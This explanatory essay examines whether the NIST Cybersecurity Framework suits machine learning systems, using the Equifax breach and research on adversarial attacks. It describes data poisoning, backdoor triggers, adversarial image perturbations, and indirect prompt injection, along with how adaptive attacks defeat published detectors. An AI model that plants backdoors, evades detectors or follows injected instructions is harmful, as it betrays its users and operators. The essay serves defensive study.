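# The NIST Cybersecurity Framework and Whether Its Model Transfers to Securing Machine Learning Systems

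## The framework and the attacks on machine learning

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) is a voluntary catalogue of security outcomes that organisations use to plan their defences against cyberattacks and explain those defences to others. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes it, is a US Department of Commerce agency that writes standards but cannot fine anyone for ignoring them. The current version, 2.0, dates from February 2024 and contains 106 outcomes. Each briefly states a result the organisation should achieve, such as maintaining an inventory of its hardware, and lets the organisation decide how to achieve it.

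Most of the practice behind the CSF was developed for servers, networks, and software with bugs that a vendor can patch. Machine learning systems have all the same security problems, plus some extra ones that arise because they learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. An attacker can alter a photograph slightly so that an image classifier mislabels it, or add bad examples to the data from which a model learns.

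### Origins and purpose

The CSF began with Executive Order 13636, which President Obama signed in February 2013. The order directed NIST to lead work on a framework for reducing cyber risk to critical infrastructure, such as power grids, banks and water supplies. NIST published version 1.0 in 2014 and version 1.1 in 2018, both titled "Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity". In *The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0*, NIST (2024) dropped that title and broadened the framework's intended audience to organisations of every size and sector.

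Adopting the CSF is voluntary in the sense that NIST does not require it. Governments can still include it in their own policies and mandates, and NIST allows for that.

For the rest of this section, the framework's most important feature is that it lists outcomes instead of instructions. One of its 106 outcomes reads "Backups of data are created, protected, maintained, and tested." A hospital might meet it with a second data centre, and a three-person charity with a hard drive in a locked drawer. NIST can leave the wording unchanged for years while storage technology changes. But the outcome alone doesn't protect data, so each organization still has to choose safeguards, which security people call controls. NIST keeps references to suitable controls in separate online resources, which it can update more often than the framework itself.

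The CSF is also based on managing risk. NIST does not intend the outcomes as a checklist, and it expects organisations to differ in which ones they pursue and how much effort they put into them. An organisation estimates how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. It may then reduce the risk, transfer it (by buying insurance, for example), avoid it by dropping the activity, or accept it. An unmet outcome may therefore be a deliberate choice rather than a failure.

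Finally, the CSF helps technical staff and executives talk to each other. A network engineer who wants money for monitoring and a finance director who wants to know what the money buys can both point to the same list of outcomes. In the arrangement NIST describes, executives set priorities and decide how much risk they can tolerate, managers turn those decisions into a plan, and the people who run the machines report measurements back up. The outcomes are so general because executives have to be able to understand them.

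### Functions, Categories and Subcategories

NIST arranges the outcomes in three levels, which together make up the Core. The six Functions divide into 22 Categories, which divide into 106 Subcategories that state the individual outcomes.

Govern covers the decisions an organisation's leaders make about how much risk to accept, who is responsible for security, what the policy is, and what to require of suppliers. Identify covers knowing what the organisation owns and what could go wrong with it. Protect covers safeguards such as passwords, staff training, encryption and backups. Detect covers finding attacks, Respond covers what people do about them, and Recover covers getting systems back to normal afterwards.

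The *Resource & Overview Guide* that accompanies version 2.0 (NIST, 2024) shows how simple the actions under these headings can be. The inventory under Identify could be a spreadsheet. Under Protect, NIST advises keeping at least one recent backup offline, where ransomware (malicious software that locks data until the victim pays) can't reach it. Under Recover, it advises staff to check that a backup is intact before restoring from it.

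NIST draws the Functions as a wheel because each one affects the others, although people often draw them as a sequence. Govern is at the hub because it shapes how an organisation carries out the other five. An organisation should work on Govern, Identify, Protect and Detect all the time, and have Respond and Recover ready for when an incident happens.

The most visible change in version 2.0 is the addition of Govern to the five Functions of earlier versions. Much of its content is older. According to NIST's published list of where each item of version 1.1 went, four whole Categories (business environment, governance, risk management strategy and supply chain) moved from Identify to Govern, some nearly intact and others heavily rewritten. The move separated these subjects from the technical inventory and brought them to the attention of the people who control budgets. Supply chain risk expanded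 the most. It now has ten Subcategories, as many as any Category in the Core, ranging from checking a supplier before signing a contract to what happens after the contract ends. Version 2.0 also came with new online examples of how to achieve each outcome and short guides for particular audiences, such as small businesses.

### One outcome from top to bottom

Following a single outcome is the easiest way to see how a Function leads to something a technician can do. Vulnerabilities are a good example because every organisation has them.

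The aim of Identify is for the organisation to understand its current cybersecurity risks. One of its three Categories is Risk Assessment (ID.RA), and the first Subcategory, ID.RA-01, is "Vulnerabilities in assets are identified, validated, and recorded." Here, an asset means anything the organisation relies on, including data, hardware, software, services and people. A vulnerability is a weakness in an asset that an attacker could use.

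The CSF gives no more detail than this. Its Informative References are tables that link each outcome, including ID.RA-01, to other standards and guidelines that explain how to achieve it. One of these is SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security and privacy controls, in which control RA-05 covers vulnerability monitoring and scanning. Under RA-05, an organisation scans its systems at an interval it chooses, and again when a relevant flaw is reported. Staff study the results and fix the genuine flaws by a deadline the organisation sets.

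A scanner is a program that examines each machine to find out, among other things, which software versions it runs. It compares these with lists of known flaws, mainly the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each reported flaw its own number. If a server runs a version with a listed flaw, the scanner reports it, which is the "identified" step in ID.RA-01. Scanners raise false alarms, so a person or a second tool checks that the flaw is really present, which is the "validated" step. The finding then goes into a register with an owner and a date so that it doesn't get lost.

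RA-05 is only one route to ID.RA-01. NIST notes that a single control may be one of many references an organisation needs for one Subcategory, and ID.RA-01 also draws on code reviews, attack exercises and reports from outsiders. The example makes the path from Function to control look somewhat neater than it is. Version 1.1 had a separate Subcategory for vulnerability scans under Detect. In version 2.0, NIST folded it into ID.RA-01, which keeps the purpose of the scans but no longer lists scanning as a separate outcome.

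### Profiles and Tiers

An organisation applies the framework by drawing up a Profile, which selects from the 106 outcomes and ranks them for its own situation. A Current Profile describes which outcomes the organisation achieves now and how well, while a Target Profile describes the outcomes it wants to achieve. NIST sets out five steps: decide what the Profile covers, gather the facts, write the Profile, compare the current and target states to produce a plan, and carry out the plan. The organisation repeats these steps as often as it needs to. A Profile can cover the whole organisation or something much narrower, such as ransomware attacks on its financial systems.

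Take an invented car insurer with a few hundred staff. A small part of its Profile might look like this.

| Outcome | Current Profile | Target Profile | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID.AM-02: inventories of software, services and systems | A spreadsheet of the head office servers | A weekly list of every server and cloud service | Branch offices and cloud services |
| ID.RA-01: vulnerabilities in assets | One scan a year, public web servers only | Monthly scans of every machine, each finding checked and logged | Internal machines; frequency; a register |
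| DE.CM-09: monitoring of hardware, software and their data | The servers keep logs that nobody reads | Automatic alerts to a staffed desk | Alert rules and two staff |
| PR.DS-11: backups | Nightly backups, never tested | Nightly backups, one copy offline, a trial restore every quarter | The offline copy and the trial restores |

The last column is the useful one, because the insurer can turn it into a budget and a list of jobs. It also shows that some jobs have to wait for others. The insurer can't scan machines it doesn't know it has, so the inventory comes before the monthly scans. The finance director can also understand the table, and so can a supplier who needs to know what the insurer will expect.

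An organisation can start from a Community Profile, which is a published baseline for a whole sector, technology or type of threat. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) have drafted one for AI, the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*.

The four Tiers describe how rigorously an organisation manages its risks. From lowest to highest, they are Partial, Risk Informed, Repeatable and Adaptive. For example, a Tier 1 organisation is mostly unaware of the risks its suppliers bring, while a Tier 2 organisation knows about them but doesn't act consistently. A Tier 3 organisation writes security requirements into its supplier agreements and follows up on them, and a Tier 4 organisation acts on information about its suppliers in near real time. NIST encourages organisations to move to a higher Tier when the risks or legal demands are greater, or when the benefit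 justifies the cost.

A Tier is a judgement about management, so an insurer could reach Tier 4, with attentive executives and excellent procedures, and still own technology that nobody knows how to defend.

### How a model learns, and where attackers get in

Suppose the insurer now builds a model that looks at photographs of damaged cars and decides whether each car is worth repairing. Its engineers start with, say, 50,000 old photographs, each labeled "repair" or "write off" by a human assessor. The model is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. At first its answers are useless. A training program feeds it photographs, measures how far its answers are from the assessors' verdicts, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this many times.

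In symbols, write *x* for a photograph, *y* for its correct label, θ for all the parameters together, and *f*(*x*; θ) for the model's answer. A loss function *L* measures how wrong an answer is. Training looks for the θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ *L*(*f*(*xᵢ*; θ), *yᵢ*)

where the sum runs over all the training examples. The engineers then test the model on photographs that it hasn't seen. If it does well, they put it to work. From that point θ stays fixed, at least until the next round of training, and customers supply new photographs that carry no label.

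Nobody ever writes a rule for what makes a car a write-off. The model's behaviour comes from the data and the arithmetic, and an attacker can try to change it by tampering with either the examples that shape θ or the photograph that arrives later.

NIST's vocabulary for such attacks comes from its publication AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It classifies attacks by the kind of system, the stage at which the attacker strikes, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Security people call those last three a threat model. The publication concentrates on attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. It leaves ordinary cybersecurity, such as someone logging in to the insurer's training server with a stolen password, to other publications.

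*Data poisoning* happens at the training stage. The attacker adds or changes training examples, which changes the sum above. Training then runs as designed, but on the wrong sum. Some poisoning aims to make the whole model unusable. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 attack on spam filters in which the "spam" examples contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, so the filter learned to block real messages. People usually notice such crude attacks because the model's accuracy drops. Targeted poisoning is harder to detect because it changes the model's answers on only a few chosen inputs.

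Careful human labelling gives the insurer only limited protection here. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies the example and someone else labels it correctly. Many real systems collect data this way. For instance, anyone can submit a file to the services that gather malware samples, and the services attach the labels. A fraudster could do the same to the insurer by filing ordinary claims with specially prepared photographs, if the company later trains on its own claims.

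A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Attackers usually plant one by poisoning the training data. In BadNets, which Vassilev and colleagues identify as the first such attack, researchers in 2017 added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a class of their choosing. The model learned to connect the patch with that class. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. At the insurer, the trigger might be a certain bumper sticker, and the model would classify every car with that sticker as a write-off. It would still assess other cars sensibly, so a test on ordinary photographs could easily miss the backdoor.

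In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a behaviour in the model during training and triggers it after deployment, which normally requires some control over the data at both stages. But many organisations now adapt a model that somebody else has trained, and whoever supplied it could have planted the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues call tampering with the model itself "model poisoning", to distinguish it from tampering with its data.

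*Adversarial inputs* are used at the deployment stage. The attacker can't change θ, so they alter the photograph instead. They look for a change δ, too small to notice, that makes *f*(*x* + δ; θ) the answer they want. To a person, *x* + δ still shows the same dented car. Researchers call it evasion when an attacker uses such an input to get past a classifier, such as a spam filter or a malware detector.

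How hard this is depends on what the attacker knows. In a "white-box" attack, the attacker has full access to the model and can calculate which pixels matter most and how to change them. In a "black-box" attack, the attacker can only send in photographs and look at the answers. Even so, Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries.

Most of this research takes place in laboratories, but some criminals also attack machine learning systems, though not always with mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial system for detecting phishing pages, the fake login pages that criminals use to collect passwords. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. The makers of these examples had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using optimisation. A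 defence that stops only optimised attacks may therefore be of little use.

*Prompt injection* targets a different kind of model, the large language model. Such a model first learns to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, mostly from the internet. Its developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on human judgements of which of two answers is better. An attacker can poison the data at each of these steps. In use, the model receives a single stream of text, which may include instructions from the company that runs the service, the user's question, and any web pages, documents or emails needed to answer it.

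A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on in the same channel, and nothing firmly separates them. Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text that the model follows as if it were a proper instruction from its user or operator. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something that overrides the operator's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the text in a web page or document that someone's assistant later reads. The victim is then often the user, who may only have asked for a summary. If the model can also use tools, such as sending email or running code, the planted text may cause harmful actions as well as wrong answers.

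Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a form field meant for something like a surname. The comparison holds only in part, because programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. Vassilev and colleagues could offer no equally reliable defense for language models in March 2025. They found that the available measures didn't give full protection, and they suggested that designers assume injection can succeed wherever a model reads untrusted material.

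### Two senses of transfer

The question of whether the CSF transfers to machine learning can be about the categories or the controls, and the answers may differ.

NIST states that the Core applies to AI systems, along with cloud and mobile ones, and the Core's categories make that claim easy to defend. The insurer's photo model is an asset, and its tendency to classify any car with the right sticker as a write-off is a vulnerability. Outcome ID.RA-01 covers vulnerabilities in assets, so it applies as written.

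The outcomes fit machine learning easily, however, because NIST wrote them to be neutral about technology, and they therefore specify very little about any one technology. It is harder to establish whether an organisation that accepts an outcome can find a control that achieves it.

The insurer now works through ID.RA-01 to ID.RA-05 again, with the photo model as the asset, and points its scanner at the server where the model runs. The scanner may well find an outdated operating system or an old version of a machine learning library, and a more specialised one may find malicious code inside the model file. These findings are useful, but the scanner won't find the sticker. A software flaw is the same in every copy of a particular version of a program, so once one person finds it, it can be listed for everyone who runs that version. The insurer's model was trained on the insurer's own photographs.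 Its weakness lies somewhere in millions of numbers that no other company has, and there is no list to compare them with. Vassilev and colleagues similarly conclude that scanning model files helps with some supply chain risks, but that finding a poisoned model calls for new approaches.

Some tools can partly substitute for a scanner. Garak and PyRIT, both open source, help developers look for weaknesses of this kind in their models, and researchers have built methods that try to reconstruct a hidden trigger in image models. The results are harder to interpret than a scanner's. Vassilev and colleagues warn that evaluations of language models capture a single moment and may underestimate what an attacker with more time, money or luck would find. A clean software scan has a similar limit, since it can't reveal a flaw that nobody has reported yet. The bigger difference is that once a scan finds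 a listed software flaw, there is usually a patch for it.

The two kinds of failure would also need different remedies. NIST could rewrite the categories if they didn't fit, but rewriting can't supply controls that don't exist, and an organisation may fill in its Profile without noticing that anything is missing. The insurer can close the gap for its web servers under ID.RA-01 by paying for more scans. It can set an equally sensible target for the photo model, but it has to leave part of the plan for reaching that target blank.

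## The Equifax breach: what the framework assumes

The insurer had to leave part of its plan blank because nobody could offer a safeguard to put there. By contrast, known safeguards existed for almost every weakness that attackers used against Equifax in 2017. Equifax had several of them in place, but they weren't working. The company is one of the three largest US consumer reporting agencies, which compile people's credit histories and sell reports on them to lenders and other businesses. The attackers stole the personal details of nearly half the US population from it.

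Two official accounts of the breach came out in 2018. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, published *Data Protection* (2018). Republicans on the House Oversight Committee (2018) released a staff report that December, after a 14-month investigation.

### From the notice to the clean-up

On 8 March 2017, the US Computer Emergency Readiness Team, a government office that warns the public about security flaws, published a notice about a flaw in Apache Struts, free software that many companies use to build web applications. Equifax used Struts in its online dispute portal, where people upload documents to challenge mistakes in their credit reports. If someone sent a file upload with a malformed header (the label that tells a server what kind of content is coming), Struts could run part of that header as code while preparing an error message.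 Anyone on the internet could therefore run commands on the server. The flaw was already on the public CVE list as CVE-2017-5638, and Apache had released a corrected version.

Equifax passed the notice on to its system administrators. According to the House Oversight Committee, the email went to more than 400 people and told them to install the patch within 48 hours. But the mailing list was out of date, as Equifax officials later told GAO, and the people responsible for the portal never received the email. About a week after the notice, Equifax scanned its network for the flaw, but the scan missed the portal.

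On 10 March, two days after the notice, unidentified individuals scanned Equifax's systems from outside, found the vulnerable server and confirmed that they could run commands on it, but took nothing. The theft began on 13 May, 66 days after the notice, in what GAO describes as a separate incident.

The attackers used the portal to query other systems for sensitive data. They found a store of personal information that also held unencrypted usernames and passwords for other databases. The portal needed only three databases, but the stolen passwords gave them access to another 48. The attackers ran about 9,000 queries, and the House committee counted 265 that returned personal data. They then removed the data in small amounts over ordinary encrypted web connections, so that the transfers looked like normal traffic.

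Equifax had a device to detect breaches like this one by inspecting network traffic. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the device needed a valid digital certificate, a kind of electronic credential with an expiry date, to decrypt it. The certificate had expired, and the device kept passing encrypted traffic through without inspecting it.

On 29 July, during a routine check, a network administrator replaced the certificate. Inspection resumed, and the administrator soon saw system commands running in ways that weren't part of normal operations. Equifax blocked the internet addresses the commands came from. The next day it saw more suspicious activity and took the portal offline, which ended an attack that had lasted about 76 days. On 2 August, it hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate and informed the FBI.

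The attackers left the logs on the affected systems intact, so Equifax could recreate the attackers' queries on a separate, faster system and see which ones had returned data and about whom. This still took weeks, partly because many of the stolen records were incomplete and some matched more than one person. On 7 September, Equifax announced that the breach had affected about 143 million US consumers. It raised the figure to 145.5 million in October after finding that a query it had counted as unsuccessful had returned data. In March 2018, it identified 2.4 million people whose names and partial driving licence details the attackers had taken, some of whom were already in the earlier total.

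### Where the two reports differ

The reports agree on the main events, and most of their differences are small. GAO says the chief security officer told the chief executive about the attack on 31 July, while the House committee says the chief information officer, David Webb, told him. The House committee puts the number of victims at 148 million. GAO gives "at least 145.5 million" because, as of August 2018, Equifax hadn't determined how much its two groups of victims overlapped. If they didn't overlap, the total would be 147.9 million.

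GAO and the House committee differ on how long the certificate had been expired. GAO reports that it expired about ten months before the breach, which would be around July 2016. The House committee found that the expired certificate had left the device inactive for 19 months. Even counted to the end of July 2017, GAO's figure comes to only a little over a year. In both accounts, the device stopped inspecting encrypted traffic long before the attackers arrived, so the explanation of the breach is the same. But the longer period would mean that more routine checks had failed to catch the problem.

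The GAO and House reports differ more in tone. House staff called the breach "entirely preventable" in the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), a summary published with the report. They also found that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains, which makes the expired certificate look like part of a habit. GAO made no recommendations and mostly reported what Equifax told it, without independently verifying the company's security controls or repairs. The House committee had broader evidence, with more than 122,000 pages of documents as well as transcribed interviews with three former employees, but one party's staff wrote its report to assign blame.

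### The failures as CSF outcomes

GAO groups the causes under identification, detection, segmentation (separating systems that don't need to communicate) and data governance. The first two nearly match the names of the CSF Functions Identify and Detect, and the rest of the case fits the framework just as easily. The table uses the outcomes from CSF 2.0, which NIST published seven years after the breach.

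| What went wrong | Function | Outcome that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| The patch notice missed the people responsible | Govern | GV.RR-02: staff know and carry out their security responsibilities |
| The scan missed the portal | Identify | ID.RA-01: vulnerabilities in assets are identified, validated and recorded |
| The flaw stayed unpatched | Protect | PR.PS-02: software is maintained, replaced or removed according to risk |
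| One compromised server led to 48 unrelated databases | Protect | PR.IR-01: networks are protected from unauthorised access |
| Passwords lay unencrypted in a data store | Protect | PR.DS-01: stored data is protected |
| Nothing limited the number of database queries | Protect | PR.AA-05: access permissions are restricted to what is needed |
| Encrypted traffic went uninspected | Detect | DE.CM-01: networks are monitored for possible attacks |
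| Equifax revised its count of victims twice | Respond | RS.AN-08: the size of an incident is estimated and validated |
| The website for victims went down often and gave inaccurate information | Recover | RC.CO-04: the public receives updates through approved channels |

Some rows could fit under other functions. The unpatched flaw was partly a failure of Identify, since nobody could patch a server they didn't know was vulnerable. The 9,000 queries could fit under Detect, since they should have alerted someone even with no limit in place. GAO notes that this was many more queries than normal operations would need.

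Matching each failure to an outcome after the fact is easy, but it doesn't show that a Profile would have prevented the breach. Beforehand, Equifax could fairly have claimed to be working on most of these outcomes. It had received and circulated warnings about flaws, scanned its network, and installed a device to inspect traffic. An employee filling in a Current Profile in April 2017 might well have written "all encrypted traffic inspected" against DE.CM-01, and only a test of the device would have shown otherwise. The House Oversight Committee blamed unclear lines of authority for a gap between Equifax's security policies and what its staff did. The chief security officer had reported to the head of the legal department. Equifax later changed this, and its new chief information security officer reports directly to the chief executive.

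The breach also exposed a weakness in how Equifax's customers managed their supplier. The Internal Revenue Service and the Social Security Administration both used Equifax to check people's identities, but Equifax didn't tell them about the breach before announcing it publicly. Their contracts required notice only of breaches in the systems that served the government. Both agencies rewrote those terms, and the Internal Revenue Service cut the notice period from 24 hours to one hour. Version 2.0 of the framework covers supplier management in the supply chain outcomes of its Govern function.

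### Four premises

In 2017, an ordinary security team could have fixed every failure in the table. The fixes depend mainly on four facts about servers, databases and networks that security staff rarely need to mention: a team can list its assets, fix flaws one at a time, tell hostile activity from normal activity, and restore a known good state. This list is an interpretation of what conventional practice relies on, and the wording isn't NIST's.

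#### Assets can be listed

The copy of Struts in the dispute portal was a distinct piece of software with a name, a version number and a location on a particular server. Strangers found it from outside the company in two days. Equifax could have collected this information from the inside, and failed to find the software through a lack of effort and organisation.

This isn't always so easy in conventional security. Programs contain other programs, often several layers down. When researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a small logging tool, in December 2021, many organisations didn't know which of their products contained it, and some had to wait for their suppliers to tell them. Employees also sign up for online services without telling the IT department. In both cases, though, the missing item is a definite thing that somebody can find and write down, and the inventory improves with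 work.

#### Flaws can be fixed one at a time

CVE-2017-5638 was the same flaw in every vulnerable copy of Struts, so an administrator in Georgia could use a warning from Washington. Apache's patch changed how Struts handled a malformed header and left the rest of the program working, so the portal could still accept documents and look up disputes. An administrator could also check the fix by sending a harmless version of the malicious request and confirming that the server no longer ran it. Each application carries its own copy of Struts, which staff have to rebuild and test, but they could finish that work.

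This premise is harder to defend than the first. Attackers sometimes use a flaw before the vendor knows about it, when there is no vulnerability number to scan for and no patch to install. Some equipment can't be patched at all. A hospital may depend on an imaging machine whose manufacturer no longer supports its operating system, and replacing the machine could cost more than a million dollars. Phishing, which GAO lists among attackers' usual techniques, exploits people's trust, which no software update can remove. Training helps, but one employee's mistake can be enough to let an attacker into a large company.

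When security teams can't fix a weakness, they limit what an attacker gains from it. The hospital puts the imaging machine on a separate network. A company asks for a second proof of identity, so that a stolen password isn't enough. If Equifax had similarly separated its databases and kept the passwords out of reach, an attacker who broke into the unpatched portal would still have reached three databases, but not all 51.

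#### Hostile activity can be told from normal activity

The administrator who renewed the certificate recognised the intrusion quickly because the dispute portal had a narrow range of normal behaviour. It received documents and retrieved the records that went with them, so system commands issued through it and thousands of searches through unrelated databases stood out as soon as someone could see the traffic.

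The attackers knew this and tried to look ordinary. They used existing encrypted channels, took the data out a little at a time, and opened the 48 extra databases with genuine usernames and passwords. With a valid password, a thief's login alone looks the same as the employee's. Phishing causes the same difficulty every day, because an attacker who has tricked someone into revealing a password at first looks like a colleague. Defenders then have to rely on signs such as the time, the location or the amount of data, all of which produce false alarms.

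So the premise holds only up to a point in conventional security. At Equifax, however, the attackers eventually had to do something the portal's real users never did, because they wanted data those users never asked for. Many intrusions include a step like this, which gives defenders something to look for even if the attackers are patient and careful until then.

#### A known good state can be restored

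Equifax could take the portal down, fix the vulnerability, change the stolen passwords and block the attackers' addresses. Clean copies of the software existed outside the company. GAO describes the theft of records and doesn't mention tampering, so the credit files could stay in use. The undamaged logs also showed Equifax when the theft began and what the attackers had done. If the attackers had altered anything, Equifax would have needed that information to choose a safe backup.

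In other breaches, attackers often delete the logs. They may also have been inside for so long that every backup contains their malicious software, or they may have hidden it in firmware, the built-in code that survives when staff wipe the disk. In the worst cases, an organisation throws the hardware away and rebuilds from original copies of its software. This is slow and expensive, but staff can compare each restored program with the original byte by byte.

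Even restoring Equifax's systems perfectly couldn't make a stolen Social Security number secret again. Many organisations, including federal agencies, checked people's identities by asking questions, based on credit files, that only the right person should be able to answer. After the breach, the US Postal Service dropped some of these questions and began posting a code to the customer's address instead. The premise covers the state of the systems, but much of the harm in a data breach happens to people outside them.

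None of the four premises is entirely true of conventional systems, and the second and third fail regularly. But the premises hold often enough for security teams to do useful work, and when they fail, the teams can usually try something else, such as isolating a machine or rebuilding it from clean copies. A fair test of whether the CSF's model suits another technology is how often the premises hold there and how good the alternatives are when they don't.

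### Whether adopting the CSF reduces breaches

The comparison also depends on how well the framework works in its original setting. The Equifax case makes it very plausible that achieving certain outcomes would have stopped the theft or made it much smaller, but it can't show that companies that adopt the CSF achieve those outcomes more often than companies that don't.

After the breach, the Internal Revenue Service, the Social Security Administration and the Postal Service each sent people to inspect Equifax's security. The Social Security Administration assessed the company against NIST's baseline controls for moderate-risk systems, which are more specific than the CSF's outcomes. Officials from all three agencies told GAO that they had found no major new problems, only some smaller technical ones. Equifax may have already repaired the serious faults, or the inspectors may have looked at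 different systems from the ones the attackers used. It would be more useful to know what the same inspection would have found in April 2017, especially whether anyone would have tested the traffic inspection device instead of just noting that it was there.

GAO also reviewed adoption of the CSF across critical infrastructure in a February 2020 report. It concluded that most of the nine federal agencies responsible for the various sectors had no method for determining how far organisations had adopted the framework. The agencies also weren't collecting figures on the resulting improvements across their sectors. Twelve organisations that used the CSF described improvements of varying size to GAO, but they were judging their own work, and there was no comparison with similar organisations that hadn't adopted it.

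Comparing the breach rates of companies that do and don't use the CSF could easily mislead. A bank is more likely than a bakery to adopt the CSF and also more likely to attract skilled attackers, so adopters might suffer more breaches even if the framework helps them. Adopters might also report more breaches because a company that improves its work under Detect will discover intrusions it would previously have missed. Equifax, for example, discovered its intrusion only after it renewed the certificate. Adoption is also hard to define, because two companies can both say they use the CSF while choosing different outcomes and setting very different targets for them.

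A convincing study would follow similar organisations over several years, check independently which safeguards were working, and count serious losses, which are harder to overlook than intrusions. Without such results, the evidence for the CSF as a whole is thin. The case for it rests mainly on the individual safeguards, whose effects are easier to observe. For example, we can tell without testing the whole framework that the corrected version of Struts would have blocked the attackers' commands.

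## Adversarial inputs to image classifiers

Apache could fix Struts because the flaw was in the code that handled one kind of header. When an image classifier mislabels a slightly altered photograph, there is no faulty line of code to fix, because the classifier does the same arithmetic that gives the right answer on the original. Researchers have looked for a remedy for more than a decade, publishing many defences that other researchers have then publicly attacked. As a result, we know more about how well the available controls work here than in most of machine learning security.

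### How small changes add up

The mechanism is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started from this case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and argued that the same mechanism explains the behaviour of large neural networks.

Suppose the insurer's photo model were linear. It would take the *n* brightness values of a photograph *x*, multiply them by a list of weights *w*, and answer "write off" if the total came out above zero. If an attacker adds a small change η, the new score is

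*w*·(*x* + η) = *w*·*x* + *w*·η

The attacker wants the last term to be as large as possible without moving any single value by more than some small amount ε. The best choice is to raise a value by ε wherever its weight is positive and lower it by ε wherever its weight is negative. Every change then pushes the score in the same direction. If the weights have an average size of *m*, the score rises by

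ε × *m* × *n*

If a classifier has 1,000 input values and weights of average size 0.1, changing each value by 0.01 can move the score by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, nobody would notice such a small change in each value, but it can raise a car's score from −0.6 to 0.4 and change the answer from "repair" to "write off".

Random noise of the same size has very little effect, because most of the changes it makes to the score cancel out. In this example, it would typically move the score by about 0.03. A model can therefore classify grainy photographs well and still fail on noise chosen by an attacker. Larger images make the problem worse because an attacker can change more values, each by up to the same limit. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values.

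A neural network isn't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers deliberately build networks from parts that behave in nearly linear ways, because such networks are easier to train. An attacker with access to the network can compute the gradient, which gives, for every input value, the direction that would make the answer worse. The attacker then moves every value by ε in that direction:

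*x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*)

The method takes a single step, and it worked on every kind of model tested. A simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate misclassified 99% of the altered digits. A small neural network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The changes were visible, but people could still read the digits. GoogLeNet, a much larger network for photographs, gave a different answer for an example picture after a change of about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

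An altered image that fools one model often fools others with different designs and training data. Keeping its model secret therefore gives the insurer limited protection, because a fraudster can train a similar model, alter a photograph to fool it, and submit that photograph.

Researchers still disagree about whether the linear account is right for deep networks. The most common kinds of network consist of many linear pieces joined together, and the account assumes that an image and its altered version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found instead that the path from the original to the altered image crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction did. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reviews several rival explanations. In one, models rely on features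 that predict the label but that a small change can erase. The insurer's model, for example, might have learned a faint texture that tends to accompany bent metal but that no assessor would notice. If this explanation is right, some of the model's accuracy comes from the same features that make it vulnerable, and removing them would make it less accurate on ordinary claims.

### Defences and adaptive attacks

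By 2017, most attempts to make classifiers label adversarial inputs correctly had failed, and many researchers had turned to detecting them, which seemed easier. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten detectors from seven papers. Three used a second neural network trained to distinguish altered images from natural ones. Three more used principal component analysis, a way of summarising how a set of images varies, and two used other statistical tests. Of the last two, one blurred the image and the other ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off to see whether its output changed.

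Carlini and Wagner tested each detector against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first didn't know there was a detector, the second knew how the defender had trained it but had no copy, and the third had full access to it. The last two can mount an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Attackers usually write a loss function that penalises an image both for getting the right label and for setting off the detector, then search for an image that does neither.

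One of the second-network detectors caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker did not know about it. An attacker with full access evaded it every time by altering the images only about 10% more than before. Another detector flagged images that looked atypical in the network's internal calculations. But on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images, the altered image looked more typical than the original 80% of the time.

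Against a fully informed attacker, five of the ten detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The most effective detector switched off random parts of the network. On CIFAR-10, it forced the attacker to make changes about five times larger, but people still couldn't see them. It also caught the first adaptive attack 60% of the time. Carlini and Wagner would have reported a fairly good defence if they had stopped there, but they then wrote a better loss function and succeeded on 98% of attempts.

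Security teams often stack several imperfect safeguards. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested whether this helps protect image classifiers and found that the combined defences were not significantly harder to beat than their individual parts. In conventional security, an attacker who gets through one layer usually needs a new skill or more luck to get through the next. An attacker targeting a classifier can instead add another term to the loss function and have a computer search for an image that satisfies all the terms.

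*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. Their designers had reported strong results against attackers with full access to the model. But seven of the defences worked by disrupting the gradients that attackers usually follow to find adversarial inputs, and the inputs themselves still existed.

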